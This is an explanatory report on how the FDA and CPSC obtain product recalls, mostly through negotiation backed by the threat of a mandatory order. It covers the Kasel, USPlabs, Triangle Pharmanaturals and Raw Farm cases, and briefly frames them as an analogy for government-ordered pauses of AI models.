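# Voluntary recalls negotiated under threat of a mandatory order, and what they suggest for AI pauses

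## How a recall order works at the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission

In a product recall, a company removes, repairs or refunds goods it has already shipped or sold. Two US agencies oversee many of the recalls that consumers hear about. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most food, as well as drugs, medical devices and cosmetics. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers household goods such as toys, furniture and appliances. Both agencies can order a company to recall a dangerous product, but they nearly always reach an agreement with the company instead. In June 2026 the US government took action over AI models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials who want to halt a model may likewise end up bargaining with its developer.

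The gap between having the power to order recalls and using it is widest for food. Congress gave the FDA power to order food recalls in January 2011. By April 2026 the agency had used it once, in 2018, against dietary supplements containing the plant product kratom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026). Companies recalled FDA-regulated food 431 times in 2024 and 523 times in 2025, according to Food Safety Magazine, which called 2025 a typical year. If the rate has been similar since 2011, the FDA has ordered well under one in a thousand of these recalls.

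### What "voluntary" means

In a voluntary recall, the company agrees to recall its product, often at an agency's request and on terms the agency has negotiated. A food company can start one at any time, on its own initiative or at the FDA's request. The alternative is a mandatory recall order, in which an agency legally requires the company to stop distributing the product and recall it.

A voluntary recall can still happen under heavy pressure. In *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory*, published in Food Safety News, Dan Flynn asked how voluntary a recall is when a company that does nothing may face criminal charges. He added that this threat might be why the FDA's power can work without the agency using it directly.

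A voluntary recall still has some legal force. A company that settles with the CPSC signs a corrective action plan, which is not legally binding on the company under the CPSC's rules. But once the CPSC has told the public about the recall, the prohibited-acts section of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to sell the product, including shops that took no part in the negotiation.

Writing as an FDA assistant commissioner, Erik Mettler explained the agency's preference for voluntary recalls in *Modernizing the Recall Process for a Healthier America* (2023). He wrote that manufacturers and distributors can respond quickly because they have real-time knowledge of their processes and products. He also wrote that the agency always gives a company the chance to recall voluntarily before ordering a recall. For food, Congress requires the agency to offer that chance.

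### The FDA's power over food

Before 2011 the FDA had to rely on companies' own recalls or go to court to get contaminated food off the market. That year the Food Safety Modernization Act amended the main food and drug statute by adding section 423 (21 U.S.C. 350l), which lets the FDA order a recall. "Food" here includes drinks, chewing gum, animal feed, pet treats and dietary supplements, which is how kratom capsules came under a food recall order.

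Section 423 does not cover infant formula, because Congress had already given the FDA a separate power to order formula recalls in 1980. It also does not cover meat and poultry, which the Department of Agriculture regulates. That department cannot order a recall, yet Food Safety Magazine counted 42 recalls under its oversight in 2025, so companies evidently agree to recalls even where no order could follow. The comparison with the FDA is loose, though, because a meat plant cannot operate without the department's inspectors, which gives the department leverage over companies that the FDA lacks.

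To start an order under section 423, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that the food is "adulterated" or that its label fails to declare a major allergen such as milk or peanuts. It must also find a reasonable probability that eating or handling the food will cause serious adverse health consequences or death to people or animals. Neither Congress nor the FDA has set a numerical threshold for "reasonable probability".

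Adulteration is a broad category. Food counts as adulterated if it contains a substance that may make it injurious to health, or if a company made it in insanitary conditions in which it may have been contaminated. The serious-harm test excludes more cases. The FDA's guidance for industry and its own staff, *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018), lists *Salmonella* or *Listeria* in ready-to-eat food, *E. coli* O157:H7 in leafy greens and botulinum toxin as typical examples that meet this test.

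Under the same guidance, the FDA may weigh inspectors' observations, laboratory results, outbreak data, complaints, and how vulnerable the usual consumers are. It may also weigh whether the company has failed to start a voluntary recall, so a refusal can help justify the order. A positive laboratory test is not essential. Congress told the FDA to include in its yearly report on the power a description of any ordered recall in which no test had confirmed adulteration, so it must have expected that some orders might rest on other evidence.

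Once the FDA has made its findings, it must give the company an opportunity to stop distribution and recall the food. It does this by sending a formal letter, the section 423 notice, to whoever registered the facility that made, packed or held the food. The FDA may set the deadline and the manner of the recall, and Congress set no minimum period. For the first such notice, in February 2013, the agency allowed two business days for an answer, according to the FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2013).

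If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA may order it to stop distributing the food immediately and to tell its suppliers, warehouses and customers to do the same. The statute, as published by FindLaw, uses the word "may", so the FDA is not required to issue an order. The agency can also limit the order to particular regions or markets if this would not compromise public health.

This first order requires the company to stop selling the food, but not yet to retrieve any. The company can have an informal hearing to contest the actions the order requires and argue that the food should not be recalled. The hearing must take place as soon as possible and no later than two days after the order. The FDA runs the hearing itself, under its own procedural rules.

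The FDA can require a recall only after the hearing. If it concludes that the food must come off the market, it amends the order to require a recall, sets a timetable, requires progress reports and provides for notice to consumers. If the grounds for the order prove inadequate, it must withdraw or modify the order. Congress gave the power to order a recall to the FDA Commissioner alone, who cannot delegate it.

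These steps can go very fast. Under the 2013 notice's timetable, a stop-sale order could have bound the company within the week, and a recall order could have followed a few days later. A company that defies an order commits an offence under the food and drug statute and risks civil fines, and FDA can also charge it fees for not complying. The older tools remain available. The agency can detain food while it asks a court for permission to seize it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Food Recalls and Other FDA Administrative Enforcement Actions* (2014) describes. The Justice Department can also sue for an injunction.

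### The CPSC's power over consumer products

At the CPSC, the process usually begins with a report from the company. Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act (15 U.S.C. 2064) requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to inform the CPSC "immediately" when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, may be defective enough to amount to a "substantial product hazard", or poses an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring someone. The CPSC interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, but it allows a company up to ten working days to investigate whether it has anything to report.

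"Substantial product hazard" is also the test for an order. The term covers a breach of a safety rule, or a defect, that creates a substantial risk of injury. A defect may create that risk because of its pattern, the number of units sold, the severity of the danger, or some other reason. A defect can therefore qualify if it poses a severe danger in a few units or a milder one in millions. Congress added that the CPSC need not compare a recall's costs with its benefits before it decides.

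After a report comes in, CPSC staff study the product and may make a preliminary determination that it contains a defect creating a substantial product hazard. This finding isn't binding, but staff use it in the negotiation that follows. They ask the company for a corrective action plan and argue with it over the remedy (refund, repair or replacement), the wording of the announcement and how to reach buyers.

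Many companies avoid a preliminary determination by joining Fast Track, a programme the CPSC started in August 1995. A company that wants to join must immediately stop sale and distribution. The CPSC's *Fast Track Questions* also requires it to file a full report with an acceptable plan that it can put into effect within 20 working days. The plan must include a remedy the CPSC approves, a joint news release, and arrangements for getting the goods back.

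Both sides benefit from this. The staff get the product off sale without having to prove anything, and the CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall* says the programme avoids an extensive technical assessment of the defect. The company avoids an official finding that its product is dangerous, which an injured customer's lawyer could use against it. An edition of the CPSC's *Recall Handbook* from the programme's early years says the programme accounted for about half of the agency's recalls. The same handbook describes recall programmes as "negotiated with companies", which is more accurate than calling them "voluntary".

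When negotiation fails, the CPSC's staff can ask the commissioners to authorise an administrative complaint, which opens a trial-type case inside the agency. This seldom happens. In July 2012 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to bring a case against a seller of magnet sets, and *CPSC Flexes Its Enforcement Muscle* (2012), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, called the filing rare. In 2021 the agency filed two complaints within about a week of each other, against Amazon and the lift maker Thyssenkrupp Access. *Recent CPSC Lawsuits Could Have Significant Ramifications for Platforms*, a note on those complaints by the law firm Kelley Drye, described the CPSC as "an agency that rarely litigates".

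The case then goes before an administrative law judge, who hears evidence and witnesses much as a court would. Section 15 requires the CPSC to offer a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies decide disputes, before it can issue an order. Consumers and consumer organisations can take part. Bargaining can continue throughout. Congress requires the judge to pass any settlement offer to the commissioners unless it is clearly frivolous or repeats an earlier one.

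The judge issues an initial decision, which either side can appeal to the commissioners. If the commissioners find a substantial product hazard, they can order the company to stop distribution, notify the public, and repair, replace or refund the product. The refund can be smaller if the consumer has owned the product for a year or more. The commissioners can also forbid the company to make or import the product for sale. A company that loses can challenge the order in federal court. One magnet seller did, and the mandatory recall of its products followed only in 2021, after what Faglioni, a lawyer at Hunton Andrews Kurth, described as multiple appeals.

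Companies object that the commissioners vote to bring such a case and later decide it. Leachco, a maker of infant loungers, made this objection in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Leachco Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission Motion to Disqualify and Stay* (2022), which described an agency that can initiate claims, adjudicate them in-house and then review the outcome. Many federal agencies work this way, with a judge who is separate from the prosecuting staff. A company that expects to lose before the commissioners has reason either to settle early or to plan for a long fight that ends in court.

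### Publicity, emergencies and penalties at the CPSC

Section 6(b) of the Act (section 2055 in the U.S. Code, 2022) makes it harder for the CPSC to make up for a slow order by telling the public which product to avoid. Before the CPSC releases information from which the public could readily identify a manufacturer, it must normally give the manufacturer at least 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair in the circumstances. If the manufacturer objects but the CPSC still plans to release the information, the CPSC must again notify the manufacturer, which can then ask a court to stop the release.

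Information in a company's own hazard report gets stronger protection. The CPSC generally cannot publish it unless it has issued a complaint, accepted a settlement in writing, obtained the company's consent, or published a finding that public health and safety require earlier disclosure. Such a finding also lets it shorten the 15-day notice period. Even with these exceptions, a joint news release is usually the easiest way to warn people, and a company that knows this can trade its consent for softer wording or a cheaper remedy. The CPSC must go through section 6(b) before it issues a unilateral warning, meaning one without the company's agreement. Congress set no comparable notice rule for the FDA's food warnings.

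In an emergency, the CPSC can act faster by suing in federal district court under section 12 of the Act over an "imminently hazardous" product, one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The court can order a recall. While the case is pending, the commissioners can also issue their own order without the hearing that section 15 otherwise requires. If the court finds that the product is not imminently hazardous, the CPSC must rescind any order to stop distribution or give notice that it issued on that ground.

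Short of that, the CPSC can ask a court for a preliminary injunction against distribution while an ordinary section 15 case runs. Each injunction lasts at most 30 days, and the CPSC must return to court for every extension. The drawback of both routes is that the agency must persuade an outside judge at the start, when its evidence may be thinnest.

A company that knowingly fails to report a hazard, sells a recalled product or disobeys a recall order can also owe civil penalties. Congress set the maximum in 2008 at $100,000 for each violation and $15 million for a related series, and inflation adjustments raised those amounts to $120,000 and $17.15 million from January 2022. The penalty for late reporting is separate from the recall, so a company can agree to everything the staff want and still owe a penalty for reporting late.

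### The two powers compared

| | FDA (food) | CPSC (consumer products) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the recall | The Commissioner alone | The commissioners, usually after a judge's initial decision |
| How soon an order can bind | Within days, once the company refuses or misses the deadline in the notice | Usually after a full case, which can take years; sooner if the CPSC sues over an imminent hazard |
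| What hearing comes first | None before the order to stop distribution; an informal one before the order to recall | A formal hearing before any order, except in an imminent-hazard suit |

The difference in timing changes what each agency can threaten. A company facing a CPSC complaint can usually keep selling while the case runs, unless a court steps in, so the agency's staff have an obvious reason to accept a reasonable offer. The FDA can stop distribution first and argue afterwards, so slow procedure cannot explain why it has issued only one order.

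### How often the FDA has used its power

Congress requires a yearly report on how many formal notices and orders the FDA issued under section 423, and how many companies did not comply. The report for fiscal years 2011 to 2013 recorded one notice, to the pet-treat maker Kasel, which then recalled its products. The FDA's next report, the *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015), recorded one more, to the supplement company USPlabs, which also recalled its products. The FDA's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress* recorded the first notice that led to an order, issued in 2018 against the kratom seller Triangle Pharmanaturals.

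The FDA's annual reports on its mandatory recall authority show no activity in fiscal years 2015 through 2017 or 2019 through 2022. The *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority FY 2024* shows none for that year either.

The notices are almost as rare as the order. The FDA sent only three in all of those years, while there were hundreds of recalls annually. Nearly all recalls happen before the agency has put anything in writing under section 423, so formal threats don't explain most of them. The reports cannot show how often FDA staff mention the power in telephone calls, which may well be where it has most of its effect.

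Published counts of "mandatory recalls" range from one to three because some writers count a notice as a use of the power. Food Safety News' *FDA Reports Only One Use of Mandatory Recall Authority To Date* counted the Kasel case, in which the company recalled its treats after receiving the letter. Flynn's later article counts three uses, in 2013, 2014 and 2018. The FDA encouraged the confusion by describing its letter to USPlabs as the second time it had "exercised its recall authority" and then describing the Triangle order as the first mandatory recall order it had issued. Both statements are accurate. The agency has reported three notices to Congress. Two of the companies recalled their products, and the third received an order.

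Congress also asked for the reports to list public health advisories, but the FDA interprets that to mean only advisories issued after a section 423 notice. If a company refuses a recall and the FDA responds with an ordinary public warning, the reports don't include the episode, so a year with no reported activity may still have included refusals.

Two such refusals occurred in October 2026. D&M, a smoked-fish company in New York, declined to recall cold-smoked sprats after inspectors found that it had no controls against the bacterium that causes botulism, and the FDA warned the public (Food Safety News, *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk*, 2026). Days later, the FDA warned about two lots of Darwin's cat food that had tested positive for *Salmonella* and that the maker, Arrow Reliance, had refused to recall (Food Safety News, *FDA issues another warning against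 Darwin's pet food*, 2026).

*Salmonella* in pet food is among the FDA's published examples of a serious-harm risk, so it looks as though the agency could meet the legal test in the Darwin's case. The sprats case is less clear because the reported evidence was that controls were missing, not that the fish contained toxin. Neither report mentions a recall order. The government had already taken a different legal action against the manufacturer, Arrow Reliance. In August 2026 the Justice Department sued to shut it down, citing illnesses that included a four-year-old boy's kidney failure.

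## The kratom order of 2018 and the two food cases that stopped short of one

The FDA responded to the two refusals of October 2026 with public warnings, but when Triangle Pharmanaturals refused a recall in April 2018, the agency ordered one. Triangle was a year-old Las Vegas business that sold powder and capsules made from kratom, a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves people take as a stimulant or in place of opioids. Kasel and USPlabs had each recalled their products within a week of receiving the FDA's notice in 2013. Triangle let its deadline pass, and the FDA issued the order three days after the notice.

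### The outbreak and the samples

The order grew out of an investigation into a *Salmonella* outbreak that involved many kratom brands. When officials announced the outbreak, they knew of 28 people ill in 20 states, 11 of whom had gone to hospital, according to NIDA, the federal institute for research on drug abuse. On 20 February 2018 the FDA advised consumers to avoid kratom altogether. By early April at least 87 people in 35 states had fallen ill and 26 kratom products had tested positive, according to *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The CDC's *2018 Salmonella Infections Linked to Kratom (Final Update)* (2018) gives a final count of 199 people in 41 states, and *A Multiple-Serotype Outbreak of Salmonella Infections Linked to Kratom, United States, 2017–2018* reports that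 54 of them needed hospital care.

State officials helped lead the FDA to Triangle. The Oregon Public Health Division collected two samples of Triangle's kratom from Torched Illusions, a shop in Tigard, and both tested positive for *Salmonella*. The FDA collected four more positive samples of products associated with the firm. On 23 March it named Triangle and a second company at the same address, Pure Distribution, as the distributors of the contaminated kratom sold in Oregon, according to The Rose Sheet's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018).

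The case against Triangle was based on what laboratories had found in its products. The FDA said that it had not linked the strains in those products to the outbreak, and it cited no customer who had fallen ill. Investigators counted outbreak illnesses from January 2017, about three months before Triangle registered as a company in Nevada.

### From notice to order over a weekend

The FDA first asked Triangle for a voluntary recall. The agency's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, later spoke of "repeated requests and actions", though its announcement gave no dates for the early attempts. Triangle denied investigators access to records about the affected products, and its employees refused to discuss the findings.

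On Friday 30 March the FDA sent Triangle the section 423 notice, warning that without a voluntary recall, an order to stop distribution could follow within 24 hours. Triangle did not comply, and on Saturday 31 March the FDA issued the stop-sale order and offered a hearing.

Triangle never asked for the hearing. The FDA's *Amended Order* (2018) treats this as a waiver, so no one argued the company's side before the agency decided. Gottlieb issued the recall order at 2:30 pm Eastern time on Monday 2 April, and the FDA announced it the next day.

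The whole formal process had run over the Easter weekend. A small company might struggle to find a lawyer in that time, but Triangle seems to have had legal help by the Monday at the latest. The FDA addressed the order to its owner care of a New York law firm and sent a copy to a second firm in Las Vegas. Triangle may therefore have chosen not to ask for a hearing.

The order covered every food product containing powdered kratom that Triangle had made, packed or held. It gave the company 24 hours to stop distribution, notify its customers and issue a press release. Within five days of starting the recall, Triangle had to supply a full product list, the quantities made and shipped, and the name and address of every customer. It also had to report each week how much product had come back.

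### What Triangle did next

Triangle then agreed to comply. Agreement did not produce a prompt recall, however, and the published dates conflict.

Triangle missed the 24-hour deadline by every account, but the sources disagree on when its recall began. RegDataLab's *F-1432-2018 Class I Terminated* (2018), a copy of the FDA's recall record, gives 6 April. The Association of Food and Drug Officials' *IMPORTANT FDA INFORMATION* (2018), posted on 20 April, carries an FDA message to state regulators saying that Triangle had not begun the recall and had not handed over its distribution records or a complete list of products. ConsumerLab's *Triangle Pharmanaturals Expands Recall of Kratom Products* (2018) dates the company's public notice to 17 April. The FDA may have recorded the date on which Triangle agreed to act, and its message to the states may have been several days old when the association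 posted it.

The missing records mattered because the FDA did not know all the products its order covered. The order named three products, all under the Raw Form Organics brand, but by 13 April the FDA's list had grown to 26 products under seven brands. While it waited for the customer list, the agency asked state officials to find shops and distributors that stocked the products, ask who had supplied them, and get the stock quarantined. It advised the states to use their own legal powers if a shop refused to stop selling.

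Triangle's notice eventually listed places the company had supplied in 24 states, from Bellingham, Washington, to Boca Raton, Florida. The FDA posted it as *Triangle Pharmataturals Recalls Kratom Products Due to Potential Salmonella Contamination*, with the company's name misspelt. Triangle told buyers to return the kratom to the shop for a full refund and said it had stopped making and distributing the products. It also said the recall resulted from an FDA order.

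The published record doesn't show whether the order retrieved most of the kratom or very little of it. The weekly reports should have given the FDA a running total, but the agency's report to Congress on the order includes no figure, and the copy of the recall record lists the quantity as "N/A". The FDA closed the recall in March 2021, almost three years after it began.

### Why this company

Some other kratom sellers cooperated with the FDA, even though they sold the same plant to the same sort of customer and the agency wanted it off the market. Three companies had already recalled kratom voluntarily when the FDA announced its order, CIDRAP reported. One seller, NutriZone of Houston, recalled four products at about the same time as the order.

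Triangle may have had less to lose than an established company, which has to think about its brand and its next contract with a large retailer. Triangle was a year old, and its website and Facebook page were offline by the time WGLT carried the NPR report *FDA Orders An Unprecedented Recall After Kratom Company Ignored Its Requests* (2018). This explanation is only an inference, since The Rose Sheet could not reach anyone at Triangle for comment and the firm's recall notice does not explain its earlier silence.

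The laboratory results also strengthened the FDA's legal position. *Salmonella* in a product that people swallow without cooking is close to a textbook case for section 423. According to the report to Congress, some of the positive samples came from unfinished product, which suggests contamination in the manufacturing process as well as in particular bottles. That helps justify an order covering everything the company made with powdered kratom, including untested products.

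A less flattering explanation for the FDA's firmness is that the agency already opposed kratom, contaminated or not. It had received reports of deaths associated with the plant, and it said there was strong evidence that kratom acts on the same brain receptors as morphine. The Drug Enforcement Administration had proposed to make two of kratom's compounds controlled substances. A kratom seller could reasonably have suspected that the FDA was using *Salmonella* as a pretext to remove a product it wanted to ban anyway.

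Gottlieb said the FDA was pursuing its wider concerns about kratom separately, and that it was acting on the contamination of "this particular product with a potentially dangerous pathogen". The order supports his account, since *Salmonella* is the only hazard it cites. The FDA also reported no section 423 notice to any other kratom seller, though it might have sent some if it had wanted to use the power against kratom itself. Its dislike of kratom may still have made it quicker to act against Triangle, but the legal grounds would have been the same for contaminated cinnamon.

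### Kasel's pet treats

Kasel Associates Industries, a Denver company, made jerky, pig ears and other dog treats for chains including Target, Petco, Sam's Club and Costco. Unlike Triangle, it had cooperated for a while. After Colorado officials found *Salmonella* in its products in September 2012, Kasel recalled particular lots three times in four weeks.

The FDA's inspection that September suggested that the contamination extended well beyond a few lots. Every finished treat the agency sampled tested positive for *Salmonella*, as did 48 of 87 swabs from around the plant, including some from surfaces that touched food. Inspectors also saw live insects and signs of rodents. The laboratory identified 14 strains of *Salmonella*, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Flexes Muscles To Achieve Kasel Pet Treat Recall* (2013). Treats made in June carried strains that matched those from September,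 so the contamination had lasted for months.

In November Colorado found *Salmonella* in another lot of chicken jerky, and this time Kasel refused to recall it. On 6 December the FDA warned the public to throw the treats away. Kasel still refused, and ten weeks passed.

The FDA inspected the plant again in February 2013 and found that Kasel had made some corrections. It decided it did not yet need to seize goods or ask for an injunction. The treats already sold were still a problem, and most had a two-year shelf life. On 13 February the agency sent a notice covering everything the plant had made between 20 April and 19 September 2012.

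Kasel announced a recall of all those treats on 19 February, six days after the notice. Food Safety News reported that an FDA spokesperson, Siobhan DeLancey, attributed the decision to the letter. The timing supports her account, because Kasel had resisted recalling a single lot for three months, despite a national warning, and then agreed within a week to recall five months' production.

The way the FDA made the threat may have helped. It delivered the letter by hand to Raymond Kasel, according to *Mike Taylor, FDA's Deputy Commissioner for Foods and Veterinary Medicine*, a post by the food-safety lawyer Bill Marler. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) observed that working-level staff issue ordinary warning letters, whereas a deputy commissioner had signed this one on the letterhead of the FDA's parent department. The firm also thought that the FDA had written the letter with a hearing in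 mind, setting out its evidence point by point. Kasel's lawyers could therefore see nearly all of the case they would have to answer.

### OxyElite Pro

The case against USPlabs of Dallas involved much more serious injuries but less direct evidence. In 2013 health officials investigated a cluster of acute hepatitis, a liver inflammation, that had begun in Hawaii and had no known viral cause. They identified 97 patients, of whom 72 reported using a supplement from USPlabs's OxyElite Pro range. At least 47 went to hospital, three received liver transplants and one died, according to the FDA's report to Congress.

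On 11 October 2013 the FDA sent USPlabs a warning letter about aegeline, an ingredient in the supplement. The law requires a company to give the FDA evidence that a new dietary ingredient is reasonably expected to be safe, and USPlabs had not done so. That made the product legally adulterated but did not by itself satisfy section 423's test of serious harm.

USPlabs denied that any objective evidence linked OxyElite Pro to the illnesses but said that, as a precaution, it would stop marketing the product, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Stopping sales did not remove the bottles already in shops and homes.

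The FDA made the finding on harm in its notice of 6 November. Its staff had reviewed the medical records of 46 patients and found that 27 had taken OxyElite Pro before falling ill. Of those 27, 17 reported taking no other supplement. This evidence suggests that aegeline damages the liver but falls well short of proving it. The FDA still concluded that the evidence met the legal test.

USPlabs recalled the products on 9 November, three days after the notice, and added another flavour to the recall ten days later. In its recall statement, USPlabs (2013) agreed with the FDA that a national recall was appropriate "as a precautionary measure", and said that investigators were still looking into a possible causal link. The company could therefore accept a recall without admitting that its product had hurt anyone.

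USPlabs's reason for agreeing to a recall is less clear than Kasel's. RAPS reported that the company attributed the recall to the October warning letter. The FDA's recall record, copied in RegDataLab's *F-1370-2014 Class I Terminated* (2014), cites the November notice instead. The notice seems the likelier cause, since USPlabs had held out for almost four weeks after the warning letter. But the notice contained both new medical evidence and the threat of an order, and either could have persuaded the company. Its lawyers would also have been thinking about lawsuits from people with liver failure.

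The same record lists 2,166,328 recalled units of one OxyElite Pro product, and RegDataLab's *F-1371-2014 Class I Terminated* (2014) lists 1,065,783 of another. Both records classify the recall as "Voluntary: Firm initiated", even though both give the FDA's formal notice as a reason for it. A count of voluntary recalls based on these records would therefore include one that a company began three days after the FDA threatened it with an order.

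### The evidence the FDA weighs

In November 2018, seven months after the Triangle order, the FDA issued its final guidance on mandatory food recalls. The guidance, which does not bind the agency, describes evidence that staff can consider but does not rank it. Laboratory results can come from raw materials, finished food or swabs of the factory. Staff can also consider whether people normally eat the food raw or cooked, and can use the Reportable Food Registry, through which companies alert the FDA to dangerous food. The vulnerable consumers they consider include infants, the elderly, certain pets and young livestock.

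The three cases had already shown how flexible this was. The FDA relied on dirty premises and swabs against Kasel, patients' records against USPlabs, and six product samples against Triangle. Gottlieb said the guidance prepared the FDA for more "robust" use of the power, according to HBW Insight's *Mandatory Recall Guidance Positions FDA For ‘Robust’ Use Of Authority*. A consumer group quoted in the same article thought the guidance added nothing to public health protection, and the four quiet years that followed support the group's view.

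### What a formal notice achieved

| | Kasel | USPlabs | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Contaminated treats and factory surfaces | Medical records of liver patients | Six contaminated product samples |
| Reported illness | A few dogs, no people | 72 hepatitis patients who reported using the brand | None linked to the company |
| Formal notice | 13 February 2013 | 6 November 2013 | 30 March 2018 |
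| Company's response | Recall after 6 days | Recall after 3 days | None by the deadline; FDA ordered a recall after 3 days |

Two of the three companies yielded to the notice, which is a better result for the FDA than it may look, because the agency sent these notices only after gentler methods had failed. Kasel had held out after a public warning, USPlabs had received a warning letter, and Triangle had turned investigators away. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, and the FDA presumably chose companies against which it thought it had a strong case.

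The companies' circumstances match who gave in better than the strength of the evidence does. USPlabs had the most room to dispute the FDA's findings and recalled fastest, while Triangle faced direct laboratory results and said nothing. But Kasel and USPlabs sold through shops across the country and had businesses to protect, so a public order would have hurt them beyond the recall itself. The Rose Sheet reported that FDA officials had expected to issue few orders because the threat could work as well. The threat failed with Triangle, and the FDA then needed the company's own records to carry out the recall it had ordered.

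## Raw Farm in 2026: a refused recall and no order

Eight years after the Triangle order, Raw Farm, a much larger food company, refused an FDA recall request, and the agency did not order a recall. Raw Farm is a family dairy near Fresno, California, and the country's largest producer of raw milk, which is milk that has not been pasteurised (heated to kill bacteria). It takes in about $30 million a year, according to ProPublica. Federal rules forbid selling raw milk across state lines for people to drink, but a dairy may sell raw-milk cheese nationally if the cheese is aged for at least 60 days.

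### From the outbreak to the recall

On 10 March 2026 the CDC told the FDA about seven *E. coli* O157:H7 infections in California, Florida and Texas. It named Raw Farm's cheddar as the suspected source, according to the FDA's incident summary, *E. coli O157:H7/Raw Cheddar Cheese; Raw Milk/Mar 2026* (2026). This type of *E. coli* can cause kidney failure, especially in small children.

The two agencies announced the outbreak on 15 March. The FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026), a page of dated updates, said that day that the agency had recommended a recall of the raw cheese and that Raw Farm had declined. By 26 March the number of cases had risen to nine. Three patients had gone to hospital, one with a serious kidney complication, and six of the nine were under five. On 30 March the FDA reported that it had asked Raw Farm again for a recall and received no reply.

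Raw Farm had recalled products more than a dozen times before. Its president, Aaron McAfee, said in a video that this was the first time it had declined to do so (quoted in *Raw Farm Recalls Unpasteurized Cheese While Denying Link to E. coli Outbreak*, Food Safety Magazine, 2026).

Ten House Democrats from the Congressional Food Safety Caucus issued a joint statement on 20 March, published by Rep. Rosa DeLauro's office as *DeLauro, Food Safety Caucus to Raw Farm, FDA* (2026). They told the company and the agency to "get it off the shelves – now" and said the FDA must use its mandatory recall power if Raw Farm kept refusing. They also offered to strengthen that power if the FDA asked. Darin Detwiler, a professor of food policy, argued in Food Safety News' *Do you recall this?* (2026) that the FDA should act if the evidence met the legal threshold.

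Shops also put pressure on Raw Farm. In *Amid E. coli outbreak, California-based Raw Farm owner pushes back*, the company's founder, Mark McAfee, told Los Angeles Times reporters Purtill and Rust that the FDA had made a "backdoor move". He said that by telling everyone it was concerned, the agency had done enough "to have stores kick you out". *Food Safety in America Just Hit a New Low*, which HEAL Security reposted from The Atlantic, said that grocery stores were still carrying the cheese while Raw Farm was refusing the recall.

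Raw Farm announced a recall on 2 April, 18 days after the outbreak became public. Beach (2026), in Food Safety News, counted 21 days from the FDA's first request, which would mean the FDA asked shortly before the outbreak became public. The recall covered block and shredded cheddar but no milk. According to the Congressional Research Service, Raw Farm valued the affected cheese at about $1.5 million, or roughly 5% of a year's revenue.

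No one is known to have fallen ill because of the delay. The last recorded illness began on 20 February, more than three weeks before the announcement. However, the CDC cautioned that the true number of cases was probably much higher, because many people recover without being tested. Later illnesses may therefore have gone unrecorded.

### "Under protest"

In its first notice, reproduced in *Notice of Recall*, a bulletin from Michigan's agriculture department (MDARD), Raw Farm called the recall voluntary and said it was recalling the cheese "under protest" and "as a path forward". On its website, the company accused the agencies of "egregious and extreme harassment toward our brand", according to the Miami Herald's *Cheese blamed in California, Florida E. coli cases recalled 'under protest'*.

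Five days later Raw Farm replaced the notice with *Voluntary Recall* (2026), which listed the changes. The company withdrew both phrases and wrote instead that it "reserves its rights and disputes being the cause of this outbreak" but was recalling the cheese in the interest of public health. It also corrected the product names. It had first told shoppers to look for "Lightly Salted Cheddar", but the label said "Raw Cheddar Original".

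Neither side has explained who wanted the changes. The FDA had reason to want them, because it posts companies' recall notices on its website and a notice complaining of coercion might lead some customers to keep the cheese. Raw Farm gave up little of substance. It still denied causing the outbreak, contested the FDA's evidence and said it was acting at the FDA's request. Reserving its rights may also have been more useful to its lawyers than protesting, if patients sued.

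The official record contains none of this. AI Analytics' *FDA recall H-0763-2026* (2026), a copy of the FDA's entry for the jalapeño cheddar, lists the recall as "Voluntary: Firm initiated", the same label the FDA gave the USPlabs recall.

### Patient interviews against product samples

When the FDA first asked for a recall, its evidence was fairly thin. Genetic sequencing had shown that the bacteria from the seven patients were closely related, which suggested a common source. But officials had interviewed only three of the patients about their food, and all three had eaten Raw Farm cheddar.

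The case was much stronger by 26 March. Officials had interviewed eight of the nine patients or their carers, and all eight reported consuming raw milk or raw cheese. The seven who could name a brand all named Raw Farm. Five of them had eaten the cheddar in 2026 and two had drunk the milk in 2025.

The CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) compared these answers with a national survey in which 6.4% of people reported consuming any raw dairy. If the eight patients had been a random sample of the population surveyed, the chance of all eight reporting it would be 0.064 to the eighth power, or about 3 in 10 billion. Frank Yiannas, a former FDA deputy commissioner, told The Atlantic that the likelihood of this being pure chance was "almost zero".

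That calculation is evidence against raw dairy in general, but the case against Raw Farm in particular is weaker. Seven of the nine patients lived in California, where Raw Farm, the country's largest raw dairy, sells its milk in shops, so many raw-milk drinkers there would name it whatever had made them ill. Officials also reported five of the eight interviews only after they had publicly named the brand, and the publicity could have influenced some answers. Investigators sometimes identify the wrong food. In 2008 the FDA warned people against eating tomatoes during a *Salmonella* outbreak and later identified serrano peppers as the likely cause.

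Still, Raw Farm's critics have the stronger argument. The bacteria were too alike for the nine infections to be unrelated, and anyone proposing another explanation has to find another food that these patients shared.

Raw Farm replied mainly by citing its own tests. Mark McAfee said the farm's laboratory had run 14,000 tests for pathogens between September 2025 and March 2026, all negative. Tests of Raw Farm cheese bought in shops in March had also found no *E. coli*. Aaron McAfee called the government's case "circumstantial evidence".

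Even this many negative tests are weaker evidence than they sound, because contamination comes and goes at a dairy and may affect only some of the cheese. California's health department told the Los Angeles Times that the shop samples might have come from different production lots than the cheese the patients ate. It still considered Raw Farm the source. Beach similarly wrote that the implicated products would have been off the market by the time laboratories confirmed the infections.

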